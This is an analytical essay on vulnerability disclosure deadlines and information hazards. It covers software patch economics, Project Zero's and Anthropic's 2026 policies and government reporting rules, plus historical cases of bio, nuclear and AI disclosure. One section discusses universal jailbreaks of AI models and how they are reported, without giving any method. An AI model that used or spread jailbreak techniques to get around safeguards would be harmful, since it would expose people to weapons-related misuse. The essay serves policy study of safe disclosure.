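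C(τ) + λ·L(τ, T).

The planner wants to minimise C(τ) + L(τ, T), which includes all of the customers' losses. A vendor that bears only part of those losses will usually patch later than is best overall. The planner can't write the patch, but it can make delay more expensive for the vendor by choosing a smaller T.

This example uses invented figures and a much simplified version of the model. Suppose patching Porter in τ days costs the vendor $360,000/τ. Customers lose $100 a day while the flaw is secret and $1,600 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears a quarter of those losses. All users install the patch on the day it appears.

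| Day of publication | Day of the patch | Vendor's cost of patching | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None before the patch | 120 | $3,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| 90 | 90 | $4,000 | $9,000 | $13,000 |
| 60 | 60 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| 30 | 30 | $12,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| 10 | 30 | $12,000 | $33,000 | $45,000 |

With any deadline from 30 to 120 days, the vendor releases the patch on the deadline, because waiting until then saves it money and waiting longer would cost it too much. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that the patch and the publication sometimes coincide. A 10-day deadline is very harmful in this example because the vendor still takes 30 days, so attackers have the details for 20 days before the patch comes out.

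The best deadline here is √(K/a), or 60 days, where K is the size of the repair job (360,000) and a is the customers' daily loss during secrecy (100). If rediscovery quadrupled that daily loss, the best deadline would fall to 30 days. If K also quadrupled, because the developers had too many other reports, the best deadline would go back up to 60 days. Most of the current dispute over 30 days is about these two quantities, and nobody has measured either of them well.

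Arora, Telang and Xu also considered patches of varying quality and found that giving the vendor more time doesn't always lead to a better patch. In another version of their model, some users can protect themselves with a workaround. The planner then publishes sooner, but the total cost can rise because the earlier publication harms users who have no workaround.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used records from CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database to study when vendors released patches. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that likelihood were otherwise constant, an expected wait of 100 days would shrink to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

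This is good evidence that publication makes vendors respond faster, although the data come from the early 2000s. It is weaker evidence about deadlines, which are supposed to work before anything is published. Vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC made a flaw public, so a freelance researcher may not get the same results as a well-known institution.

### Project Zero's record

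Few institutions get as much attention from vendors as Project Zero, which is backed by Google and publishes its reports for the whole industry to read. By its own count, Project Zero had published 95 flaws without a patch by 29 July 2025, out of a total of 2,131, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time.

"In time" includes the grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws counted since the grace period began in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 in the 14 days after that. Those 238 were 80% of the 298 flaws still open on day 90, as one would expect if many vendors work towards the last possible date, like the vendor in the model. Before the grace period began, Project Zero had published 35 of 204 flaws (17%) without a patch.

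For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, the team let vendors set the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. After the deadlines began, one vendor responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product over seven years, and another released security updates twice as often. Project Zero chose both examples, and other things also changed in those years, including the number of attacks that made the news.

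Project Zero also admits that some vendors fix the bugs it reports before those reported without a deadline. Part of its success may therefore come from delaying fixes for other people's reports. That advantage would disappear if every finder set a deadline.

Project Zero argued in its policy FAQ that publishing unfixed flaws does not meaningfully help attackers. A typical report covers only one link in the chain of flaws needed for an attack, and turning it into something usable takes skill and money. Anyone who has both could attack in other ways. Project Zero also relied on there being only a handful of such cases. Both points are weaker now. The team based its new policy partly on AI tools having made exploits much quicker to build, and shorter deadlines could mean that far more than a handful of flaws are published before they are fixed.

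### Two new policies in November 2026

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero announced a rule called "Full X", under which it publishes every flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. X is 90 now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Anthropic followed on 16 November with shorter deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
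|---|---|---|
| Deadline at the start of 2027 | 90 days, then 60 from 2 February | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest |
| Deadline in January 2028 | 30 days | No further change announced |
| Extra time for a vendor that is nearly finished | None | 14 days on request |
| Full details after a patch | On the deadline, whenever the patch came | Usually 30 days after the patch (previously 45) |
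| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days, under Google's general policy | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

Both organisations cite the growing risk of rediscovery, which makes secrecy more dangerous, and Anthropic adds that models can now help write the fixes, which makes repairs easier. Both changes favour a shorter deadline. Project Zero also gives an administrative reason. It now finds so many flaws that it has trouble negotiating with each vendor over whether a fix counts, and Silvanovich wants a rule that both sides can automate.

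A message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) raises another possible reason for shorter embargoes. Maintainers now use public AI services to write fixes and advisories for flaws still under embargo. If a service trains on what its users type, a later model might help someone else find the same flaw. The writer asks whether shorter embargoes would reduce this risk. They probably would, since training and releasing a model usually takes months, but the message gives no example of a flaw being exposed this way.

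The two organisations disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero ignores it because, in its view, attackers are just as likely to find a mild flaw as a severe one, while Anthropic gives vendors 15 more days for less severe flaws. Both approaches suit the reports each organisation sends. Project Zero's are all fairly serious, so sorting them further would achieve little. Anthropic sends thousands of reports of every grade, and a maintainer with 20 of them needs some indication of which to fix first. Waiting longer on less severe flaws is also reasonable even if attackers are equally likely to find them, because they would do less harm.

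People can argue about severity ratings. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will generally accept the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who lowers a flaw from high to medium gains 15 days. Project Zero's rule avoids such arguments.

They also disagree about whether to withhold details after a patch. Silvanovich considers a waiting period pointless once the patch is out. Anthropic waits 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to update. The evidence on patches supports Silvanovich's view when attackers are skilled and the product is popular. For a small program that few people study, the extra month may protect some users.

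### A flaw fixed on day 47

To explain 90+30, Project Zero used the example of a vendor that fixes a flaw on day 47. The details would come out 30 days later, on day 77. For a fix on day 83, they would come out on day 113. The same two flaws, and one fixed on day 20, would fare quite differently under the new rules:

| Day of the fix | Public under 90+30 | Under Full 90 | Under Full 60 | Under Full 30 |
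|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, 17 days before the fix |
| 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, 23 days before the fix | Day 30, 53 days before the fix |

The new rule, currently set at 90 days, keeps the details of the day-47 flaw private for 13 days longer than before. Any flaw that the vendor fixes before day 60 also stays private longer. Vendors that take longer than that have less time before the details become public, and those that need more than 90 days also lose the grace period.

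Under the 30-day rule, users of the product patched on day 47 would spend 17 days with a public flaw and no patch. The rule makes sense only if vendors who now take 47 days start patching in under 30, or if an attacker would probably have found the flaw by then anyway.

The closed reports on Project Zero's 2026 list had a median fix time of 42 days, so more than half would have missed a 30-day deadline. But the vendors had no reason to aim for 30 days, and they have more than a year to prepare.

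### Who does the repairs?

Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often. They mainly worried that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their procedures. Silvanovich accepts this and says it is why the deadline is being shortened in stages. She still sees some short-term benefit in delay, although less than there used to be.

The vendors also feared that they would have to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones. Project Zero's older answer was that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors would have to sort all reports by impact. That works if the vendor can keep up. Suppose a team can fix 10 flaws a month but receives 30 reports a month, each of a different flaw and with a 30-day deadline. Whatever order it chooses, 20 flaws a month will become public without a fix. It can make sure those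 are the least harmful 20, but only if it ignores some of the deadlines.

Some vendors might also stop trying if they knew they could not meet the deadline. In the 10-day row of the economic example, for instance, the vendor takes 30 days whatever the planner does. Project Zero again relies on its gradual schedule, which it calls challenging but realistic. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys, who defended the change on other grounds, told ITPro that attackers had never agreed to the extra 30 days.

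The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers will "burn out and give up". According to ITPro, Silvanovich replied that volunteer-run projects had fixed every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. This is a strong answer for Project Zero's own reports, and it suggests that the slow fixes in the 2026 list come from companies, which have paid staff but also more testing to do and more products to update.

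It doesn't answer the objection for Anthropic, which sends far more reports. Anthropic says that by 2 November maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of its 5,087 reports but patched only 629. Some of the reports were only days old, and Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch. Still, some maintainers asked the company to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

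False reports also take up time, because somebody has to read each one to find out that it is false. Curl's Daniel Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Curl is an unusually well-examined program, so a larger share of the reports sent to other projects may describe real flaws.

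Anthropic says it will keep including a patch or mitigation where it can, and will agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. It also offers maintainers free scans and use of its models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports exceptions for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, and Anthropic has not said which deadline those follow. Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious reports that were already past the old 90-day limit and still unpublished, so it has itself found it hard to enforce a deadline against overworked maintainers.

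Some maintainers still prefer a shorter period. Michael Catanzaro, who tracked security reports for GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August 2026. He told Help Net Security that GNOME's developers usually either fixed a valid flaw within a few weeks or left it alone until the deadline, so the extra two months achieved little. He thought a shorter deadline would have suited GNOME even without the flood of AI-generated reports.

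### OpenAI leaves the date open

OpenAI also uses AI models to find flaws in other people's software, but it has no fixed deadline. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company says it left the timelines open because it expects its models to find more complex flaws, which may take longer to fix properly. Project Zero and Anthropic also expect AI to find more flaws, but they draw the opposite conclusion.

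Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company usually waits for the vendor's permission to publish, but may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, if nobody answers, or if the vendor has not acted with "appropriate diligence". The policy doesn't define diligence, so a vendor knows that OpenAI might publish but not when. In the economic model, the deadline works because the vendor knows the date in advance and can plan for it. A vague threat probably does less to speed up a slow vendor, though it also lets OpenAI avoid publishing a hard-to-fix flaw, like the one in PHP, halfway through the repair.

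The policy was still in this form in July 2026. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports that in October, after the PHP repair, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws in widely used software and asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long disclosure windows should be. OpenAI doesn't appear to have set a deadline since.

Under the proposal, maintainers and researchers first prepare and test the fix, then tell selected organisations that need time to act, such as hosting companies and the makers of security filters. Governments hear next, then a wider group of distributors and operators, and the public hears when the patch ships. The choice of whom to tell early depends on an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret, and maintainers have the final say. Telling more organisations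 early gives them time to prepare, but also creates more possible sources of a leak.

### When the government hears first

Maintainers and finders can't always decide this for themselves. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. These duties apply from 11 September 2026. The manufacturer reports through a single platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national team that responds to attacks:

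1. Within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, it sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and any measures that users can take.
3. Within 14 days of having a fix or mitigation available, it sends a full description, including the flaw's severity and impact.

The national team normally passes the information to its counterparts in other member states where the product is available, but it can delay this for security reasons. The manufacturer also has to tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. The law sets no deadline for publishing the technical details.

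In October 2023, more than 50 security experts objected to an earlier draft in an open letter. They warned that dozens of government agencies would hold a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could use and thieves could steal. They wanted the law to forbid intelligence agencies from using the reports, and to require a report only after a mitigation was available. The list includes only flaws that attackers are already using, but a flaw that one group is using against three companies can do far more damage if the list leaks.

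China's rules cover many more flaws. Since 1 September 2021, a company that provides network products in China has had to report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody is exploiting it. If Porter's vendor sold the program there, it would have had to tell the ministry by 7 March, 74 days before the patch. The European duty would have applied in Porter's case only if the vendor learned of an attack.

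The Chinese rules also bar finders from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a fix, unless they agree with the vendor that it is necessary and report this to the authorities first. Finders may not release programs made to exploit the flaw, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the vendor. A researcher in China therefore can't impose a 30-day deadline the way Project Zero does.

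The Log4Shell case showed that the ministry expects to be told about flaws early. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, which had not made Log4j, reported the flaw to the software's developers on 24 November 2021. Chinese media reported that in December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly informed it.

In the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry can reach organisations connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* had already suggested that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days because of the rules. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the number of detected zero-days also rose worldwide in 2021, and Microsoft did not show that attackers had taken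 any particular flaw from a mandatory report.

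## What changes when the thing disclosed cannot be patched?

A 30-day disclosure deadline makes sense only if the vendor can produce a fix and users can install it. The human immune system can't be patched like software, and a developer who blocks one way of misusing an AI model may leave many others open. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked how far the lessons of computer security apply in other fields. They worried that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from the debate over software flaws without checking whether the reasons for them also applied to AI.

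### Why software favours disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares what publication gives attackers with what it gives defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the same thing anyway, while defenders gain a lot if they can turn the knowledge into protection that works well once people have it. These conditions usually hold for software. Other people often rediscover the same flaws, changing a few lines can remove a flaw completely, and copying the repaired program to a million computers costs almost nothing.

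Locks are harder to fix than software because someone has to visit every door. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Many locksmiths already knew of the weakness, and some burglars probably did too, so the disclosure mainly informed building owners. But many owners will decide that replacing their locks isn't worth the money.

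A rough calculation shows how these factors work together. Suppose that without publication, attackers would discover a method after Y months and then use it unnoticed for U months before defenders started work on a countermeasure. With publication, both sides start today. The countermeasure takes equally long to build in either case, and once in place it stops a share e of the attacks. Publishing then changes the total harm, measured in months of unhindered attacks, by

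(1 − e)·Y − e·U.

The first term is the harm from publishing, because people spend Y more months exposed to attacks that the countermeasure can't stop. The second is the benefit, because the countermeasure is ready U months sooner relative to the first attack. In this table U is always eight months, the median time that the zero-days in Bilge and Dumitraş's study stayed secret while attackers used them. The other figures are invented.

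| Share of attacks stopped (e) | Months until attackers find it anyway (Y) | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 24 | Saves 6.4 months of attacks |
| 50% | 24 | Adds 8 months |
| 50% | 3 | Saves 2.5 months |
| 0% | 24 | Adds 24 months |

If there is a good patch, publication helps even if attackers would otherwise have needed two years to find the method. If a countermeasure stops only half the attacks, publication helps only if attackers would have found the method within eight months anyway. If there is no countermeasure, publication just brings the attacks forward. A researcher who first tells the defenders privately can improve the outcome whenever there is a patch or a partial countermeasure.

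### Flaws in AI models

Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons, and add filters that block others. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available methods. Other attackers can therefore probably find some too, so keeping one jailbreak secret protects people only briefly.

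For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the patch gap (the delay between a fix's release and its installation) almost disappears, because the developer can change the filters for everybody at once. But the developer can't take back what the model has already told people. A model that people have downloaded is harder to fix. The developer can release a safer version, but the old copies keep working, and their owners may not want the new one.

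How well the fixes work is disputed. Google says that repairing such flaws "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and cites this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both claims can be true, because if a model has a hundred universal jailbreaks, a developer may be able to fix any one of them within days and still have an unsafe model.

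The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. When one company blocks it and someone describes the fix, attackers can try the jailbreak on the others, just as Porter's patch could expose a competitor's customers. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, note that a conscientious finder might have to notify a dozen organisations, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more. Their tool, FLARE-AI, prepares one report for every developer, coordinator and incident database that the flaw affects. The finder has to answer six questions and can answer up to 30.

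At its release in July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports directly to only a few organisations. Staff at one of them, CERT/CC, will review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Sending a report to more companies makes a leak more likely, as with any embargo. But a jailbreak that works on five models needs five repairs, whereas one vendor can often repair a software flaw for everyone.

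Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaint is that many finders have no safe way to report a jailbreak. They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route, and that both companies' programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

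The companies also decide how severe each report is, mostly by unpublished criteria, and a company that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to rate reports as less severe. The two critics would themselves benefit from better access, and one of them, Gleave, runs FAR.AI, an organisation that tests models for developers. But they quote the programmes' agreements, so their account of the terms doesn't depend on their motives.

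Under the proposal, developers would accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade each report, notify all the affected companies at the same time under a limited embargo, and publish how long each took to respond. Simultaneous notice is a sensible way to handle shared flaws. But the proposal sets no specific deadline, and a deadline is harder to justify here than for software. If the only remedy by the deadline is a filter that stops half of the attempts, publishing the method would be hard to defend, but publishing only that the model remains vulnerable would at least inform its users.

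Publicity has already led defenders to shift resources. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic then opened a reporting channel for such jailbreaks, with no confidentiality agreement, and worked with other companies on a common severity scale. The evidence about attackers is thinner. The critics cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. These reports suggest that attackers are interested, but they don't link that interest to any particular disclosure.

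### A warning that reached al-Qaeda

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif, about chemical and biological weapons. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*. He wrote that, for all the danger of these weapons, the group had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with frequent claims that they were easy to make. The two men started a programme the following month.

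Al-Zawahiri's account is the clearest known case of an attacker crediting a public warning for his interest in biological weapons. He was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the story. The case fits Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard, because the existence of biological weapons had been public knowledge for decades. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been referring to a warning by William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and described how many people the same amount of anthrax could kill.

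But the message can't be the whole explanation, because al-Qaeda already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. Harmouch (2026) traces the group's work to this long-standing ambition. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought the interest began with the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* mentions frustration with a stalled nuclear effort as another possible motive. The warnings may have turned a group that already wanted such weapons towards one kind.

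Officials' warnings seem to have affected al-Qaeda's attention much more than its spending. The group's biological weapons programme had a budget of between $2,000 and $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain what he needed and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A successor was still working when the US-led invasion forced the group to abandon its laboratory in late 2001. The warnings may also have misled the group, since biological weapons turned out to be hard to make. If officials had described the difficulties as vividly as the possible death toll, they might have attracted less interest and still told the public what it needed to know.

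### Bird flu and the details that came out

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had changed the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group had similar results. Neither group had published yet, so for several months people knew what had been achieved but not the details.

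The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December the board recommended publishing them without the details that would let others repeat the work. It wrote in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that it wanted to share the news that the virus could evolve in this direction, which had been uncertain until then, but withhold the means of misusing it. On the disclosure ladder, this meant publishing the idea and withholding the data. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the board also feared full details would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

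The plan depended on getting the details to people who could use them to protect against bird flu. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that *Nature* and *Science* agreed to it in principle, provided that the US government set up a way to share the missing parts. No such system existed. The researcher has only one vendor to tell with Porter, but the defenders against bird flu were health ministries, vaccine makers and laboratories in dozens of countries. In March 2012 the board was still calling for a secure way to reach them.

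That month the board examined revised papers and reversed its position. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after corrections. The majority now thought the data would not enable anyone to misuse the work in the near term and could help countries watch for dangerous changes in the virus. It also worried that other countries would stop sharing their own information if the United States appeared to be keeping the data to itself.

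The six dissenters disagreed with both judgements, thinking that Fouchier's paper did enable misuse and that surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The virus might also evolve along a different path in nature, so attention to these mutations could distract the people watching for it. In effect, the majority and the minority disagreed about e, the share of the harm that a defence based on this knowledge could prevent. The simple calculation is also less useful here, because defenders in software can learn from the first victims of an attack and protect everyone else, whereas the first outbreak of a new pandemic may cause most of the harm.

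This case can't show how quickly outsiders would have filled in the details after the announcement, because most of the likely competitors agreed to stop just when it might have drawn them in. Two groups had reached the result at about the same time without an announcement to help them, so the work was within reach of leading laboratories, and the board expected others to consider similar experiments. But the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in January 2012, which was extended and lasted a year, according to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The case does show that a small field, dependent on public money and easily identified laboratories, can hold back in a way that the world's vulnerability researchers can't.

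The clearest change was that governments took more notice. In 2007 the board had proposed a framework for overseeing dangerous research. It then waited for an official response until the bird flu papers made the subject prominent, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* A US policy on such research followed in March 2012, and a stricter one for H5N1 in February 2013.

### The toxin nobody could check

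In 2013 scientists in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that none of the seven existing antitoxins worked against it in their tests. The scientists published the discovery but left out the genetic sequence. Scientific American reported that the journal intended to add the sequence once somebody had made a suitable antitoxin.

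This looks like the right decision if the danger was as great as they believed, since e was close to zero until a new antitoxin existed. But other scientists couldn't check that belief without the material. NPR (2014) reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked for the bacterium in 2011 and didn't receive it until January 2014. A scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute said his side could have had a head start of two years or more.

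When the CDC and others examined the toxin, they found that it was a hybrid of two known toxins and that an existing antitoxin could neutralise it. The CDC's Robert Tauxe told KRCU (2014) that he did not think it posed a new threat. The finding removed the main argument for withholding the sequence, and CIDRAP quotes one of the scientists involved as saying that it made the release less risky. However, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, notes that existing antitoxins work much less efficiently on this toxin than on the standard ones.

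The announcement made the danger seem much greater than it turned out to be, and secrecy then prolonged that mistaken belief. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reproduce the toxin because of the news. The mistake might have been discovered two years earlier if the team had published nothing at first and given the CDC the bacterium when it asked. Withholding details from the public is a separate decision from withholding them from defenders, and most of the avoidable harm in this case came from withholding them from defenders.

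### Warning about something nobody can build

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same forms. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite ones. The scientists feared that immune systems and natural predators would largely fail to recognise it, and that it could spread through people, animals and plants. They expected that nobody could make one for at least a decade. They asked researchers not to attempt it and funders not to pay for such work.

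A warning about mirror bacteria can stop the people most likely to make one first, who would probably have been well-meaning scientists who thought it would be interesting or useful. Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The calculation above misses this effect because it treats the people who build the dangerous thing as attackers. It therefore ranks mirror bacteria as the worst kind of thing to publicise, since there is no good countermeasure and attackers would need many years to get there alone. For scientists, the countermeasure is an agreement among a few laboratories and funders, which is much easier to reach before anyone has devoted a career to the work.

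A rule of this kind had existed for bird flu. Under the 2013 US policy, the government could fund work that made H5N1 more transmissible only if the same virus could plausibly arise naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would never arise naturally, research on it protects nobody and only creates the risk that it escapes. Mirror bacteria would fail this test. But Epstein points out that the broader 2024 policy omitted the principle and covered only government-funded research.

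The warning changed beliefs about the danger more than beliefs about what was possible, because scientists had discussed mirror life openly for years. It also brought attention and some money to the risk, and led to a series of international meetings from 2025. It is unknown whether the warning also interested anyone hostile, and it may stay unknown for a long time. Al-Zawahiri's message is a reason to worry that it did. But al-Qaeda could begin its programme a month later, however badly, whereas somebody with the same intentions who read the 2024 warning would have had no means of starting. That leaves time to make rules before such a programme becomes possible.

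### Two weeks after Hiroshima

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August Stalin put the Soviet bomb project under a new Special Committee, led by his security chief Lavrentiy Beria, and created an industrial organisation to carry out its orders. The project's main laboratory had employed fewer than a hundred people in the spring of 1944, but by 1950 the CIA estimated that several hundred thousand were working on the programme, many of them prisoners. The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949.

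The dates strongly suggest that Hiroshima changed Soviet priorities, but the Soviet Union already thought a bomb was worth pursuing. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a weapon. The secrecy itself was evidence of a weapons project to someone who knew the field. Soviet spies had been sending reports since 1941, and the Soviet laboratory had been at work since 1943. By the summer of 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which their team later copied.

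Hiroshima mainly convinced the Soviet leaders who controlled funding for the bomb. Soviet physicists had believed for years that a bomb was possible, but Stalin and Beria were occupied with the war against Germany and suspected that some of their spies' reports were planted. After 6 August, nobody could doubt that the weapon worked or what it meant for Soviet power. The end of the war in Europe in May had also freed factories and people, and President Truman had told Stalin in July that America had a new weapon of unusual force. On 12 August, the US government published the Smyth Report, a long official account of how it had organised its bomb project. The Soviet government created the Special Committee to run its own project eight days later, so the effect of the bombing can't be fully separated from that of the report.

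The historian David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* that without espionage the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so spying saved perhaps two or three years. Nobody can make a similar estimate for the announcement, because there is no case for comparison in which the bomb existed but the news did not get out. Bostrom argues that if the leading country is already far ahead in conventional weapons, rushing to build a fission bomb long before its enemies could have built one may only bring forward the day when they have one too.

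Ten German scientists with no money or spies heard the same news at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where the British were holding them and secretly recording their conversations. Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German project, at first refused to believe the report. He had greatly overestimated how much material a bomb would need. Knowing that a bomb had been built led him to look for his mistake, and eight days after the news he gave the others a lecture with a much better estimate and a broadly correct explanation of how the bomb worked. He could draw on newspaper reports and years of earlier work, but the newspapers didn't contain the calculation.

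That is about as close as history comes to a test of how a bare announcement affects an expert. It also shows the limits of such an announcement. Heisenberg needed eight days to correct a calculation, but the Soviet Union, which had far better information, needed four years to produce the material and build the bomb. With software, the person who works out the answer can often use it the same evening.

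## Did announcing AI models without releasing them speed up others?

Heisenberg could correct his calculation with pen and paper, but matching a rival's AI model takes months of work and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Even so, a developer that announces a new ability but withholds the model tells its rivals that the ability is possible and worth pursuing, much as the Porter researcher did in the post of 6 March.

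In 2020 Toby Shevlane reported that some researchers thought the risky thing about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced but not released, was the paper describing it. The paper persuaded many readers that a much larger model would be much more capable. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) quotes this and adds an argument about hype, defined as attention combined with a belief that something is worth copying. In Bostrom's terms, hype is both an attention hazard and an idea hazard.

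### Two students and a withheld model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user gives it. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released bigger versions in May and August and the largest in November.

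ConnorJL, a Munich undergraduate, announced a copy of GPT-2 1.5B in June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates that he spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, mostly in April and May. Google provided the expensive part, about a week on a large cluster of its AI chips, for free. He had never worked with this type of model before. He planned to release his copy on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His code never matched the original's full performance.

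Two master's students at Brown University did publish a copy in August. Google again supplied the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* to cost about $50,000. They adapted the public code of a similar model, Grover. On most of their tests, the copy predicted text about as well as the original.

OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and the graduate students who recreated it wanted to show that it wasn't. They told Analytics India Magazine (*OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*) that nobody needed a rich, elite laboratory for this kind of work. They also argued that releasing such a model would help defenders, because these models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

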